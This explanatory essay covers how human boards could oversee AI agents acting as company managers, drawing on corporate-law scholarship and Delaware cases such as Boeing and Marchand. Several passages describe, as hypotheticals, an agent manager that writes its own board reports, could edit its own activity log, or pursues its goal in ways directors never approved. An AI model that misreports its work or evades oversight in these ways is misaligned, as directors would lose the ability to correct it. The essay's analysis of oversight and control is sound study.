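# Human boards and AI-run management: how directors could supervise agent managers, and when their control is only nominal

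## What a company board does, and when its control is only nominal

Company law makes a board of directors responsible for directing a company or for supervising those who manage it. Management means the chief executive and the other officers, who run the company day to day under authority that the board gives them. Until recently people filled both roles, but companies have begun to give parts of a manager's job to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves (ordering stock, paying suppliers, signing contracts) with little step-by-step instruction. An agent manager is an AI agent that does the work of a company officer or manager. It may decide faster than human directors and have far more information about the business, so they might only appear to control it.

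### From shareholders to management

Shareholders elect a company's directors but do not run the business themselves. The board appoints a chief executive, who hires and instructs everyone else. Under the corporation statute of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board either manages the company's affairs or directs others who do. Some countries, including Germany, split the work between a supervisory board and the management board it appoints.

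Directors should in turn be accountable to shareholders, who can vote them out. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm, found that 89% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American listed companies, put all their directors up for election every year. These elections are a weaker threat to directors than that figure suggests. Some critics call shareholders' power to remove directors a myth. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, finds this a little overstated but agrees that a campaign against a sitting board is difficult and expensive when thousands of investors each hold a small stake. Directors can also spend company money to defend their seats.

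A board's strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. S&P 500 companies appointed 61 new chief executives in 2025, by Spencer Stuart's count, up from 47 the year before. Yet 69% of nominating committee chairs told the firm they spend ten hours a year or less on succession. Boards also approve the company's strategy and its largest transactions, such as mergers. Lawyers use the term "reserved powers" for decisions that management may not take without the board's own vote. The rest of the job is monitoring. Directors read the accounts, question the officers and follow the main risks. In Delaware, a duty of oversight obliges them to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to act on its warnings. An override right backs all of these functions, allowing the board to stop, reverse or replace a management decision, or to replace management itself.

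A company's board doesn't vote on most of what the company does. It governs those activities indirectly, by choosing the people in charge and limiting what they may do without its approval.

### Why directors depend on management for information

Most directors are outsiders. The average S&P 500 board has 10.7 members, 9.2 of them independent under stock exchange rules, which broadly means they have no job with the company and no other significant tie to it. These boards met 7.1 times a year on average in Spencer Stuart's latest count, down from 8.1 a decade earlier.

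Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports survey results from the National Association of Corporate Directors in which an independent director's time rose over a decade from under 250 hours a year to more than 300. Spencer Stuart's own survey (2024) found lower figures, 242 hours for directors of public companies and 148 for those of private ones. Each director therefore gives a public company about six to eight full working weeks a year. Sikora doubts that directors' hours can grow much further, because a director who spends too much time inside the company starts to look less independent of it.

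Much of that time goes on reading. Before each meeting, directors receive a board pack, the papers on which they base their questions and votes. Pantelides (2026), in *Effective board reporting*, puts the average pack at 220 pages, 27% longer than in 2019, and estimates that a director would need 7 to 20 hours to read it. Directors reportedly spend about four hours, or roughly a minute a page, though Pantelides calls that figure anecdotal. In survey data she cites, 63% of respondents were not confident that directors had read the whole pack. Pantelides works for Board Intelligence, which sells board-reporting tools and benefits if companies think the problem is large. Her page counts are plausible, though, because Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, cites a range of 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period.

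Who writes the board papers matters more than how long they are. Managers and their staff write them, and a senior executive sponsors each one. They choose what goes in, what goes first and what ends up in an appendix. These choices can leave directors uninformed even when nobody is dishonest. One finance chief used the term "saturation bombing" for the habit of writing down everything about a subject in the hope that some of it would help. Of Pantelides's respondents, 54% said that the key messages in their packs were hard to find. Many directors also have no other view of the business until the next pack arrives. In the survey behind Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% said that they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. The legal scholar Alces argues from facts like these that part-time directors who learn almost everything second-hand cannot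 answer for a large company, and that the board has outlived its purpose.

### The old complaint about rubber stamps

Critics accused boards of rubber-stamping, or approving proposals without the scrutiny that could lead to rejection, long before anyone proposed an AI manager. The classic study of it is *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) by Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, who interviewed chief executives and directors at length about what their boards did. The myth was that boards set strategy, ask searching questions and pick the chief executive. Mace found that they offered advice and stepped in during a crisis but otherwise mostly went along with management. Many were "mere rubber stamps for top management", as the encyclopaedia article *Myles Mace* sums up his finding. He did credit boards with one indirect effect, which was that officers prepared more carefully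 because they knew they would have to face the directors.

The complaint predated Mace's book and continued after it. Douglas (1934) had argued for separating the board from the managers, using a fight between two factions on the board of the Texas Corporation as his example. In the late 1970s the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, listed what critics were saying, and *The way it was* reprints the list. The critics said that chief executives handpicked their boards, and that directors turned up, took little part and collected a fee.

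Solomon (1978), in *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which American courts had ordered to add outside directors and board committees. He judged this remedy too simple for such an intractable problem and called the effort to revive the board anachronistic.

Boards have nonetheless kept moving toward the formal independence that the courts favored. In 2004, 73% of S&P 500 chief executives also chaired the board that was supposed to supervise them; Spencer Stuart now puts the share at 39%. But formal independence does not prove that directors act independently. James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that the most efficient way to win more board seats was to ingratiate oneself with the directors who control appointments and to stay out of decision control, according to Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make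 for influence*.

None of this evidence measures how often boards stop bad proposals. Mace's interviews, for instance, record what people believed about their own boards. But the evidence is enough to show that perfect control is the wrong standard for judging a board that supervises agent managers. The better comparison is with a board of the same quality supervising human managers.

### What changes when the managers are AI agents

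Tobias argues in *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)* that agents move faster than quarterly board meetings, and asks directors whether they know which customer records, payment systems and public communications their companies' agents can already reach. Human managers also act between meetings, but a large decision usually takes them days of drafting and negotiation, during which a colleague can object or telephone the chair. An agent with authority to pay can go from idea to payment without that delay.

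The volume of decisions is a separate problem. Suppose an agent manager makes 1,000 decisions a day, an invented figure but a modest one for a system that sets prices or answers customers. Ten directors who each work 300 hours a year would have about thirty seconds to review each decision, and no time left for strategy. So they have to sample decisions, set limits in advance or rely on summaries. Directors already supervise large human workforces this way, and never see most of the decisions employees make. But many copies of a single model can make the same mistake at once, whereas a clerk's bad judgement usually affects only that clerk's own decisions.

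Directors also know less about AI managers than about human ones. About three in ten independent directors on S&P 500 boards are current or former chief executives, so they can judge a human chief executive's plan partly from having done the job. Henderson and Smith note in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* that directors rarely have comparable direct experience of AI from their careers. A review of filings from January to November 2025 found that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed any AI training for their directors. Some companies may train directors without disclosing it, but the knowledge gap is probably real. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, is likely to widen it.

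The change that most damages the board's position is that an agent manager may write the reports that directors use to judge it.

When an agent manages a company, the system under review supplies the evidence for the review. Pantelides treats AI as a drafting aid and relies on the executive who presents a board paper to take responsibility for its contents, whatever tool produced the text. If an agent is the management, no executive has that responsibility. Human officers also report on themselves, but a human team includes a finance chief, a lawyer and an internal auditor, each with their own reputation and legal duties, and any of them may contradict the chief executive. If one model does all those jobs, the board can lose this source of disagreement without noticing.

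Directors could check agents in ways they cannot check human officers. An activity log records what an agent did, when, and on what authority, and in principle it can cover every order, payment and message. No company can record everything its human managers say to each other. With a complete log, an auditor working for the board could search for every payment above a limit instead of asking management whether there were any. The auditor could also give a copy of the agent an invented case and watch what it does, which would be hard to do with a human chief executive.

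The advantage depends on who keeps the log and whether anyone reads it. If an agent can edit its own log, the log is no more reliable than a person's account, and any log shows actions more reliably than reasons. Many companies are also some way from having one. Tobias asks boards to begin with a basic inventory of their agents, listing what each can access, what it can do and who approved it. He cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which only about 30% of organisations had reached meaningful maturity in governing such systems.

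### A test for nominal control

A board's control is nominal when it has formal authority but would not change what management does, however bad the proposals were. The approval rate is a poor way to detect this, because a board that scrutinizes proposals perfectly can have nearly the same rate as one that doesn't scrutinize them at all. Suppose management brings 200 proposals to the board, of which 4 are bad, meaning that a fully informed board acting for the company would reject them. A board with perfect scrutiny would reject those 4 and approve the other 196, or 98%, while a board with no scrutiny would approve all 200.

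A better test compares how the board treats bad proposals with how it treats good ones:

J = (chance that the board rejects a bad proposal) − (chance that it rejects a good one)

Statisticians call this Youden's J, after William Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests. A test that flags the sick and the healthy equally often is worthless, and so is a board vote that approves good and bad proposals equally often. Perfect scrutiny gives a J of 1. When J is near zero, the vote barely depends on the quality of the proposal, and the board's control is nominal whatever its approval rate.

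| Board | Bad proposals rejected (of 4) | Good proposals rejected (of 196) | Approval rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scrutiny | 4 | 0 | 98% | 1.00 |
| No scrutiny | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 2 | 98 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Careful but fallible | 3 | 10 | 93.5% | 0.70 |

The coin-tossing board has no more control over quality than the board that approves everything, though most observers would find it formidable because it turns down half of what management wants. The careful board rejects three out of four bad proposals (0.75) and 10 out of 196 good ones (0.05), so its J, the difference between these rates, is 0.70.

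J also accounts for the effect that Mace noticed. Officers who expect hard questions may drop their weak proposals before the meeting, and the approval rate then rises towards 100% because the board's control is real. J remains high in that case because it depends on what the board would do if a bad proposal arrived.

J does not measure how much harm each mistake does, so a board with a J of 0.70 may still ruin the company if the one bad proposal it misses is a disastrous merger. With only 4 bad proposals, chance can also change J a lot. A board that catches half of all bad proposals in the long run would still miss all four in one set out of sixteen. Directors also rarely know at the time which proposals are bad, so a company that wants to measure J may have to plant some bad ones.

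This test covers only what management brings to a vote, and an agent manager may do most of its work without one. For decisions made without a vote, the directors' override right can be measured the same way, as the chance that they stop an agent when it is acting badly minus the chance that they stop it when it is acting well. A stop counts only if it comes in time to prevent the harm.

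## The self-driving subsidiary: what legal scholars leave to human directors

An override right is useless unless a person holds it. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller asked what company law could still do if nobody held one. They imagined a subsidiary (a company owned by another company, its parent) that performs one narrow function, with software making all its decisions and no human on its board. They expected such companies to appear before AI could match people at every task, because a narrow business needs only narrow skills.

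Removing the directors entirely makes it easier to see which of their jobs someone has to do. Scholars broadly agree that people would still choose the software and its goals, but disagree about whether directors must also check what it does.

### Less disloyalty, more to oversee

The argument starts with ordinary companies that use AI to help their staff. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise when one person acts for another but has interests of their own. The agents here are human managers and employees, not AI agents. *Robots in the Boardroom*, by the German law professor Möslein, quotes Adam Smith's complaint that directors of other people's money would never watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. Much of company law exists to keep these costs down.

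Armour and Eidenmüller think AI reduces many agency costs, because a company needs fewer people to produce the same results and an automated process has no private interests to serve. But somebody has to choose, train and test the system, and those choices affect the whole business. Agency costs may therefore move to the top of the company, where a few people make decisions with large consequences, rather than fall overall. Managers could even use AI to entrench themselves.

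Directors then have to oversee what the two professors call data governance. It covers which data the company may collect, which model it uses, how it measures the model's success, and whether the model's predictions are relevant to the company's goals. Measuring success is harder than it looks. In an invented example, software screens 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the company can choose between two settings. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the software flags.

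| Setting | Payments flagged | Frauds caught (of 100) | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% | 99.0% |
| Narrow | 50 | 48 | 96% | 48% | 99.5% |
| Wide | 400 | 95 | 24% | 95% | 96.9% |

A board that asks only how accurate the software is will choose the narrow setting, which misses 52 frauds. The wide setting catches 47 more, but it delays six or seven additional honest customers for each extra fraud it catches. Which is better depends on the company's goals, which engineers cannot decide for the directors. Armour and Eidenmüller also warn of "dashboard myopia", the habit of managing by whatever is easy to count. Dashboards rarely show long-term risks or harm to outsiders.

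Few boards were organised for this work. Only 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013, and fewer than 7% had a compliance committee in 2017. The professors see a case for a separate data governance committee, with independent directors recruited for their technical expertise. They were fairly hopeful that independent directors could do the job, because the AI of 2020 learned from large sets of labelled examples and so worked best on problems that many companies share. Strategic questions, which are rare and specific to one firm, would stay with people. That limit holds less well now, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes agents that research a market and develop a business plan from very general instructions.

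### A taxi with its own company

In one of the thought experiment's examples, a corporate group could put each of its self-driving taxis into a separate company, and software would take the orders, send the car and bill the passenger. The parent would save on staff. It would also limit its liability, because someone injured by a taxi can normally claim only against the company that owns that taxi.

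Some legal systems already leave room for companies with no human directors. Cayman Islands law does not require any director to be human. Delaware requires directors to be human, although on one reading of the statute a company's charter can dispense with the board altogether. Britain requires at least one human director.

Armour and Eidenmüller write that the growing importance of oversight is "abruptly neutered" once the last human director leaves. A duty of oversight binds directors, and this company has none. It also has no managers who might act carefully for fear of personal liability. Investors in the parent can still pursue the people who decided to make the subsidiary self-driving, but an injured pedestrian has no human in the subsidiary to pursue.

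Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each taxi company owns assets worth $50,000 and a serious accident does $2 million of harm to other people. A faster driving setting earns an extra $3,000 a year per taxi but raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 0.5% to 1%. The expected harm rises by $10,000 a year, far more than the setting earns. But the company can lose only its $50,000, so its own expected loss rises by just $250. Software with the goal of maximising the company's profit would choose the faster setting, and nobody at the parent would have decided that the extra accidents were acceptable.

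Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledge that human owners of thinly funded companies have the same incentive, but they expect automation to "supercharge" it because software pursues its goal rigidly. They ask whether we would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price.

Since no director regulates the company from inside, the professors propose that the law set a range of permissible goals. The founders would declare, when they register the company, that its software pursues a goal within that range, and the authorities would wind the company up if it later strayed. The professors do not want registrars to decide case by case which companies are socially acceptable, since that would deter risky but worthwhile investment.

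They accept that this is not enough, because software with a good goal can still make mistakes and break the law. So they would also make the company strictly liable, meaning it pays for harm even if no one was careless, and require it to carry insurance. In the taxi example, an insurer covering the full $2 million would raise the premium by at least $10,000 for the faster setting. The same software, with the same goal, would then choose the slower setting.

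Insurance works here only if the insurer knows which setting the taxi uses and how it affects the risk. Armour and Eidenmüller think private insurers would price such risks better than government agencies. That seems optimistic for a new system with no accident record. They also expect countries to compete for investment with lax rules, at least in the short run.

Fagan sees less need for new law when a company's owner is identifiable. He argues that existing law probably prohibits most companies without human managers, and that where it allows them, courts can still hold the creator liable through established doctrines such as "piercing the veil", which makes shareholders pay a company's debts. Armour and Eidenmüller would limit that remedy to abuse of the corporate form. An honest group whose taxi software fails would then not be liable, which makes their case for compulsory insurance stronger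 than Fagan's case for relying on existing law.

### What remains for the parent's board

The parent's directors are responsible for deciding to make the subsidiary self-driving. Somebody must also write the subsidiary's goal, and in a corporate group that would naturally be the parent. In the taxi group, the directors would decide whether the software maximises profit over one year or ten, what safety limits it must stay within and how much money each company holds. A parent that owns all the shares can normally also close the subsidiary or change its charter, which is a crude override right. None of these powers lets a director intervene in a particular journey.

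German law tells a management board to act in the "best interests of the company" and leaves the managers to work out what that means. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that software would need a much more exact goal. Someone would have to specify how much the share price counts, over what period, what other goals the company has, and which takes priority when they conflict. A human chief executive settles most of these questions while doing the job, often without noticing. The directors of an automated company would have to settle them in advance, or let whoever configures the software do it.

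That second possibility worries practitioners too. *Boards of directors have critical new responsibilities in the AI era*, an article for company leaders, urges boards to ask what an AI system optimises for and which trade-offs it accepts, rather than leave these questions to the technology team.

Automating management does not make the choice of a company's goal any more technical. The law professor Christopher Bruner argued in 2019 that new technology leaves the core issues of corporate purpose unchanged. If he is right, directors who hand the choice of goal to a data scientist are leaving the old question of whom the company serves to fewer people. In Delaware, where the statute allows only human beings to be directors, the board would still be responsible for the result.

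### Who chooses and instructs the software

Some scholars expect technology to do away with boards. David Yermack of New York University foresees companies that post their transactions on a shared ledger, from which any investor could draw up the accounts at any time. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggest that algorithms may eventually make better governance decisions than people, since they process more information and have no competing interests. The monitoring board would then have little to do except choose the algorithms.

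In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) reply that these predictions compare a perfect machine with an imperfect human. Real machines have owners and users, and a person selects and controls them. The main question is whether that person has a conflict of interest, because the conflict would taint the technology too.

Software for setting executives' pay shows how this could happen. One American firm, Equilar, generates scores that compare a chief executive's pay and performance with those at similar companies. Even if the score is calculated correctly, it could flatter a chief executive whose staff chose the comparison companies. In the taxi group, an executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to give the software a one-year goal. The software would then cause problems by following its instructions exactly.

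Enriques and Zetzsche use Wells Fargo to show why people hope for a technical solution. The bank admitted to opening some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge, and the scandal had cost it more than $4.5 billion by 2020. Software might have detected the pattern, but only if someone had decided to give it access to sales data, because the fraud began in the retail sales department. Enriques and Zetzsche also expect overconfidence to make matters worse for a while, as boards come to trust systems they do not understand.

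This objection deserves more weight than the predictions it answers, because it holds however good the software becomes and weakens only if people stop choosing and instructing it. In a companion piece, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), Enriques and Zetzsche accept that giving up human control might solve the core problems of corporate governance, but add that humans would by then have "more pressing issues to worry about".

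Martin Petrin, another company law scholar, predicts that AI systems will become directors. If software also ran the company day to day, the board and management would merge into one function, and nobody inside the company would supervise anybody else. Whoever supplies or configures the system would then have the conflict of interest. Armour and Eidenmüller cite Petrin for the option of holding the software's vendor liable, but they reject it because the company that deploys the software is usually best placed to prevent a failure.

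### What directors may hand over

Möslein starts from the law on delegating work to people. Company law lets directors delegate because they cannot do everything themselves, and he sees no reason why they should not delegate to software too. But directors must keep the ultimate management function, and they must supervise what they delegate, as an English judge held in a case about the directors of Barings, a failed bank. Möslein takes this to mean that directors should choose an AI system and its tasks carefully, and understand the technical guidelines that drive it, though not every line of code. He adds that supervision seems to require humans to double-check the AI's decisions.

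A board cannot meet that last requirement when an agent manager makes 1,000 decisions a day. Möslein's other comparison, with algorithmic trading, is more practical. German law requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, limit the size of trades and prevent erroneous orders. He would hold directors to similar standards when software makes management decisions, and a board can meet these without reading every decision.

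Möslein also thinks directors may one day have a duty to use AI. Directors are legally expected to inform themselves before they decide. Once most boards use software that predicts better than people, a board that refuses to use it may look careless. Directors could then have to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

According to Fagan's summary of her work, Katja Langenbucher holds that boards which delegate decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it, or they cannot carry out their fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for the company. Her condition rules out a system that directors have no power to stop, but it is not enough to prevent nominal control, because directors can have an unlimited right to overrule the software without knowing when to use it.

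### Checking a tool that outperforms the checkers

Fagan asks whether directors need human checkers. He imagines a company that sells automated tax preparation, whose software scans the tax code and updates its own advice. The board could pay human specialists to check each update. But if the software is better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could probably meet their duties just by making sure that it stayed better, perhaps by confirming that it was up to date. The law already lets managers rely on subordinates in whom they have good-faith confidence, and he would extend this to algorithms.

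Whether he is right depends on what happens when a checker disagrees with the software. Suppose the software prepares 100,000 tax returns and gets 500 wrong. Human checkers catch 60% of these errors but object to 2% of the correct returns. Their J, the measure from the previous section, is a respectable 0.58. They would catch 300 errors and raise 1,990 false alarms.

If the company always followed the checkers and each false alarm spoiled a correct return, it would end up with 2,190 wrong returns instead of 500, and Fagan would be right to remove the checkers. If the company instead reviewed the 2,290 returns they objected to and decided each one correctly, it would cut its errors to 200. A checker who is worse than the software on average can therefore improve the result, as long as the two make different mistakes. Whether the improvement justifies the cost of the reviews is a business decision.

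The calculator comparison is also imperfect, because anyone can verify arithmetic and calculators have proved reliable over decades. Directors who want to know whether tax software still outperforms specialists need evidence from outside the software, most obviously a sample of returns that competent people have checked. Fagan's argument therefore supports checking only a sample of returns, but not giving up human checking altogether. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the worst case, since misreading a single new rule could spoil thousands of returns at once.

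### Whether setting the goal is enough

Directors who set a goal and judge the results would be doing much the same job as boards do now. Part-time outside directors rarely know how a chief executive achieves the year's profit. If this kind of oversight counts as control of a human manager, it is fair to ask why it should not count as control of software.

Part of the answer is that a human chief executive is restrained by more than the goal. One who is told to raise profits also knows, without written instructions, that killing pedestrians is not an acceptable method, and may go to prison for ignoring this. Armour and Eidenmüller assume that algorithms simply optimise the goal they receive, in neither good nor bad faith. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because today's language models absorb many human norms in training. But it also takes for granted that a model will pursue exactly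 the goal it receives, and a board cannot be sure of that.

Möslein hoped to deal with this before the software starts work. He expected a straightforward analysis of a robot's code to show whether it would follow the rules, so the law could rely less on judging conduct afterwards. This might work for a program made of written rules, but it works poorly for a system whose behaviour comes from a vast number of learned settings that even its developers cannot read as rules. Möslein also doubted that shareholders, supervisory boards or company courts had the expertise to control algorithms.

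Judging by results can also fail because some results come too late. A single taxi on the faster setting would have a serious accident about once a century, so its company's records would almost never reveal the problem. A parent with 1,000 taxis should expect about 5 serious accidents a year on the slower setting and 10 on the faster one. Ten would be a strong warning, since the slower setting would produce ten or more in only about 3% of years, but by then the faster setting would have caused roughly five additional accidents. Until accidents begin to mount, the directors have no more reason to stop the fast taxis than the slow ones, so the J of their override right is close to zero.

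Directors who could see the cars' speeds, or have an engineer run the software in a simulator, might find the problem within days. They would need to see what the software does to reach its goal, but not understand how it works. Setting the goal and watching the results may well be enough for an automated company whose mistakes are small, quickly noticed and easy to reverse, such as one that sends out a newsletter. If mistakes are rare but severe, a board that cannot examine the company's methods has very little control.

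Directors also need to see the methods to keep the goal up to date. Fagan, who expects oversight to erode, concedes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because nobody can fully foresee how circumstances will change. A profit goal that was safe when the taxis served a quiet suburb may be dangerous once the software sends them into a crowded city centre. The parent's directors can revise the goal in time only if they learn that the taxis have moved.

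## Delaware law and the Boeing case: what a board may delegate and must still watch

Delaware law lets directors delegate widely but expects them to watch for lawbreaking and dangers to the public. Suppose a Delaware company makes child car seats, and its board wants an AI agent to do the chief executive's work, including setting production targets, choosing suppliers and handling complaints. Current law probably allows this, but with conditions that matter more for an agent than for a person.

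### Giving an agent the chief executive's work

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* lets a board direct others instead of managing the company itself. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human, but section 142 does not require this of officers. Its drafters evidently had people in mind, since it provides for an officer's death and resignation.

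The car-seat company could avoid the question of whether an agent can hold office. Under section 142, one person may hold several offices, and failing to elect officers does not affect the company's existence. If the bylaws don't require a chief executive, the board could appoint one human officer to sign documents and keep the minutes, and give the agent the chief executive's work without the title. A listed company would also need people to certify its financial reports under federal law.

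Section 122(5), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, makes any delegation of authority to an officer or agent subject to section 141(a). "Agent" there has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and a court might see an AI agent as only a tool the company uses. The board remains responsible for directing the business whether the AI is legally an agent or a tool.

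### When delegation becomes abdication

The leading case on how much authority a board may delegate involved a human chief executive with an unusually strong contract. James Donald ran DSC Communications, a telephone equipment maker, under an agreement that made him responsible for its general management. If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave and collect a payment that one shareholder, Grimes, estimated at $20 million. Grimes argued that the directors would never dare to overrule Donald and had therefore abdicated their duty.

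The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). It treated an informed decision to delegate as a business decision like any other, and held that a contract is not an abdication merely because it limits what the board can do later. DSC's directors could still overrule Donald if they were willing to pay for it.

Replacing an AI agent can be expensive, even without a severance package. Suppose the car-seat company would lose $15 million in sales during the three months that people needed to take over from its agent. Under *Grimes*, that loss alone would probably not make the delegation unlawful, even if it made the directors so reluctant to switch the agent off that their control was nominal, because they could still do it. The argument that the directors had abdicated would be stronger if nobody at the company could run it without the agent, because they could not then use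 their right to override the agent, whatever loss they were willing to accept.

Kahl argues instead that directors may delegate operations but not responsibility for the criteria by which the company frames, prioritises and supervises its actions. The agent could choose who makes the buckles, for example, but the directors would have to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a defective buckle. That is a sensible rule for a board to adopt, though it is stricter than the rule in *Grimes*. The dispute there was about the price of overruling an executive, and no one claimed that Donald had set the company's priorities alone.

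### Contracts that bind the board

A board can also lose control by promising someone else a veto, because directors who need permission for most important decisions are not directing the company. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his consent before taking various actions (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate*). In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held that much of the agreement violated section 141(a).

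Delaware's legislature reacted within months by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise, in contracts with current or prospective stockholders, not to take certain actions or to get someone's consent before taking them, despite section 141(a). The Delaware Supreme Court then reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026, without deciding whether the founder's veto was valid in substance. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the shareholder sued too late, nine years after the signing.

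The new section matters to a company with an agent manager because the agent's supplier may want a promise that the board will not override or replace the agent. An ordinary supplier cannot use section 122(18), which covers only contracts with stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. A supplier that bought shares might try, and a court would then have to decide whether it had signed as a stockholder or as a supplier. A founder with a large stake could use the section more easily. If the car-seat company's founder had great faith in the agent, the company could apparently agree not to replace it without the founder's consent.

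Section 122(18) does not let such a contract override the company's charter or include a term that would be illegal in a charter. Within those limits, the contract could require directors to get a shareholder's permission before dismissing management.

### Relying on what the agent reports

Directors who delegate must rely on what others tell them, and section 141(e) protects them when they do so in good faith. The protection applies to reliance on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also applies to reliance on information from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise.

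Mojica argues in *AI In The C-Suite* that an AI system fits none of these categories. It is not an officer, employee or committee, and it is not an expert because it cannot bear responsibility or explain the limits of its methods. She writes that every case so far under the section has concerned information that people gathered and produced. If she is right, the car-seat company's directors would lose this statutory protection when they depended most on what management told them.

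A lawyer for the directors could reply that the section protects reliance on "the records of the corporation" without requiring a human author, so sales figures that an agent enters in the company's accounts might qualify. The lawyer could also argue that a human officer who presents the agent's analysis to the board is still an officer making a report. Mojica asks whether the protection extends to directors who rely on experts who rely on AI, but leaves the question open.

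An older ruling suggests that adding a human presenter would not always help. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court refused them the protection they claimed under section 141(e), partly because the chief executive was largely uninformed about the agreement he was recommending. It held that the section protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. An officer who reads out an agent's conclusions without being able to explain them would be in a similar position to Trans Union's chief executive.

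Directors who lost the protection of section 141(e) would not automatically be liable, but they would have to defend their decision in other ways, such as by showing that they had tested the agent's past forecasts before accepting a new one.

### From Caremark to an ice cream factory

The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after investigators looked into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996 the Court of Chancery considered whether the directors were to blame for not noticing. It held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information, though they may decide how elaborate the system is.

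The bar for holding directors liable is high. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach the duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Carelessness is not enough. Nor does the duty make directors answer for misjudging a business risk, so in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit which claimed that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. The car-seat company's directors would probably be safe if its agent lost a fortune on a new line of pushchairs, but they would be in more danger if the agent had ignored reports of broken buckles.

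For two decades these claims almost always failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that one could survive. Three people had died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria. Tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's factories over the previous two years. Managers had the results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors ever saw them.

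Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had food safety manuals, inspectors visited its factories, and managers regularly told the board about operations. A lower court had accepted this, but the Supreme Court answered that all of it took place below the board. No board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the directors had no regular time to discuss it. Managers had passed on some favourable information about safety and left out the alarming reports. The court regarded food safety as "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it.

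### What Boeing's directors knew

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Boeing had fitted its 737 MAX airliner with software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to force down a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157.

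Before shareholders sue on a company's behalf, they must normally ask its board to bring the claim. They can skip this step if at least half of the directors are too compromised to consider the request fairly, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, had to decide whether that was true of Boeing's board, and in doing so she assumed the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. The shareholders had used their right to inspect internal records, so they could describe what the directors had and had not received.

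| Information | Who had it | What reached the board |
|---|---|---|
| Production, costs and competition with Airbus | Management | Regular reports |
| Problems with MCAS during development | Company pilots and engineers | Nothing |
| Employees' complaints about safety | Managers | Nothing |
| The Lion Air crash | The public | A message from the chief executive about a week later |
| Press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS | The public | The chief executive's rebuttal |

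The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and his colleagues largely decided what the directors heard about safety, since no rule required management to report on it. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee oversaw risk, but it focused on financial and production matters. One former director said the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

Boeing's lawyers argued that directors had been involved in safety when they discussed the plane's development, visited a factory and followed the plane's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration. Zurn was not persuaded because, as in *Marchand*, passing a regulator's tests did not show that the board had a system of its own. Managers reported on safety to the board at their own discretion, and the news was usually good. She concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had completely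 failed to set up a reporting system.

She also let the claim proceed on the second ground, that the board had ignored a warning. Directors knew about the Lion Air crash, but their first call about it came more than three weeks later and was optional. According to the shareholders, the directors treated the crash mainly as a publicity and production problem and accepted management's assurance that the plane was safe. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

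The lead director later told reporters that the board had considered grounding the plane after the first crash. The shareholders alleged that this was untrue, and Zurn took the statement as a sign that the directors had known what they should have been doing. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so no trial tested the allegations.

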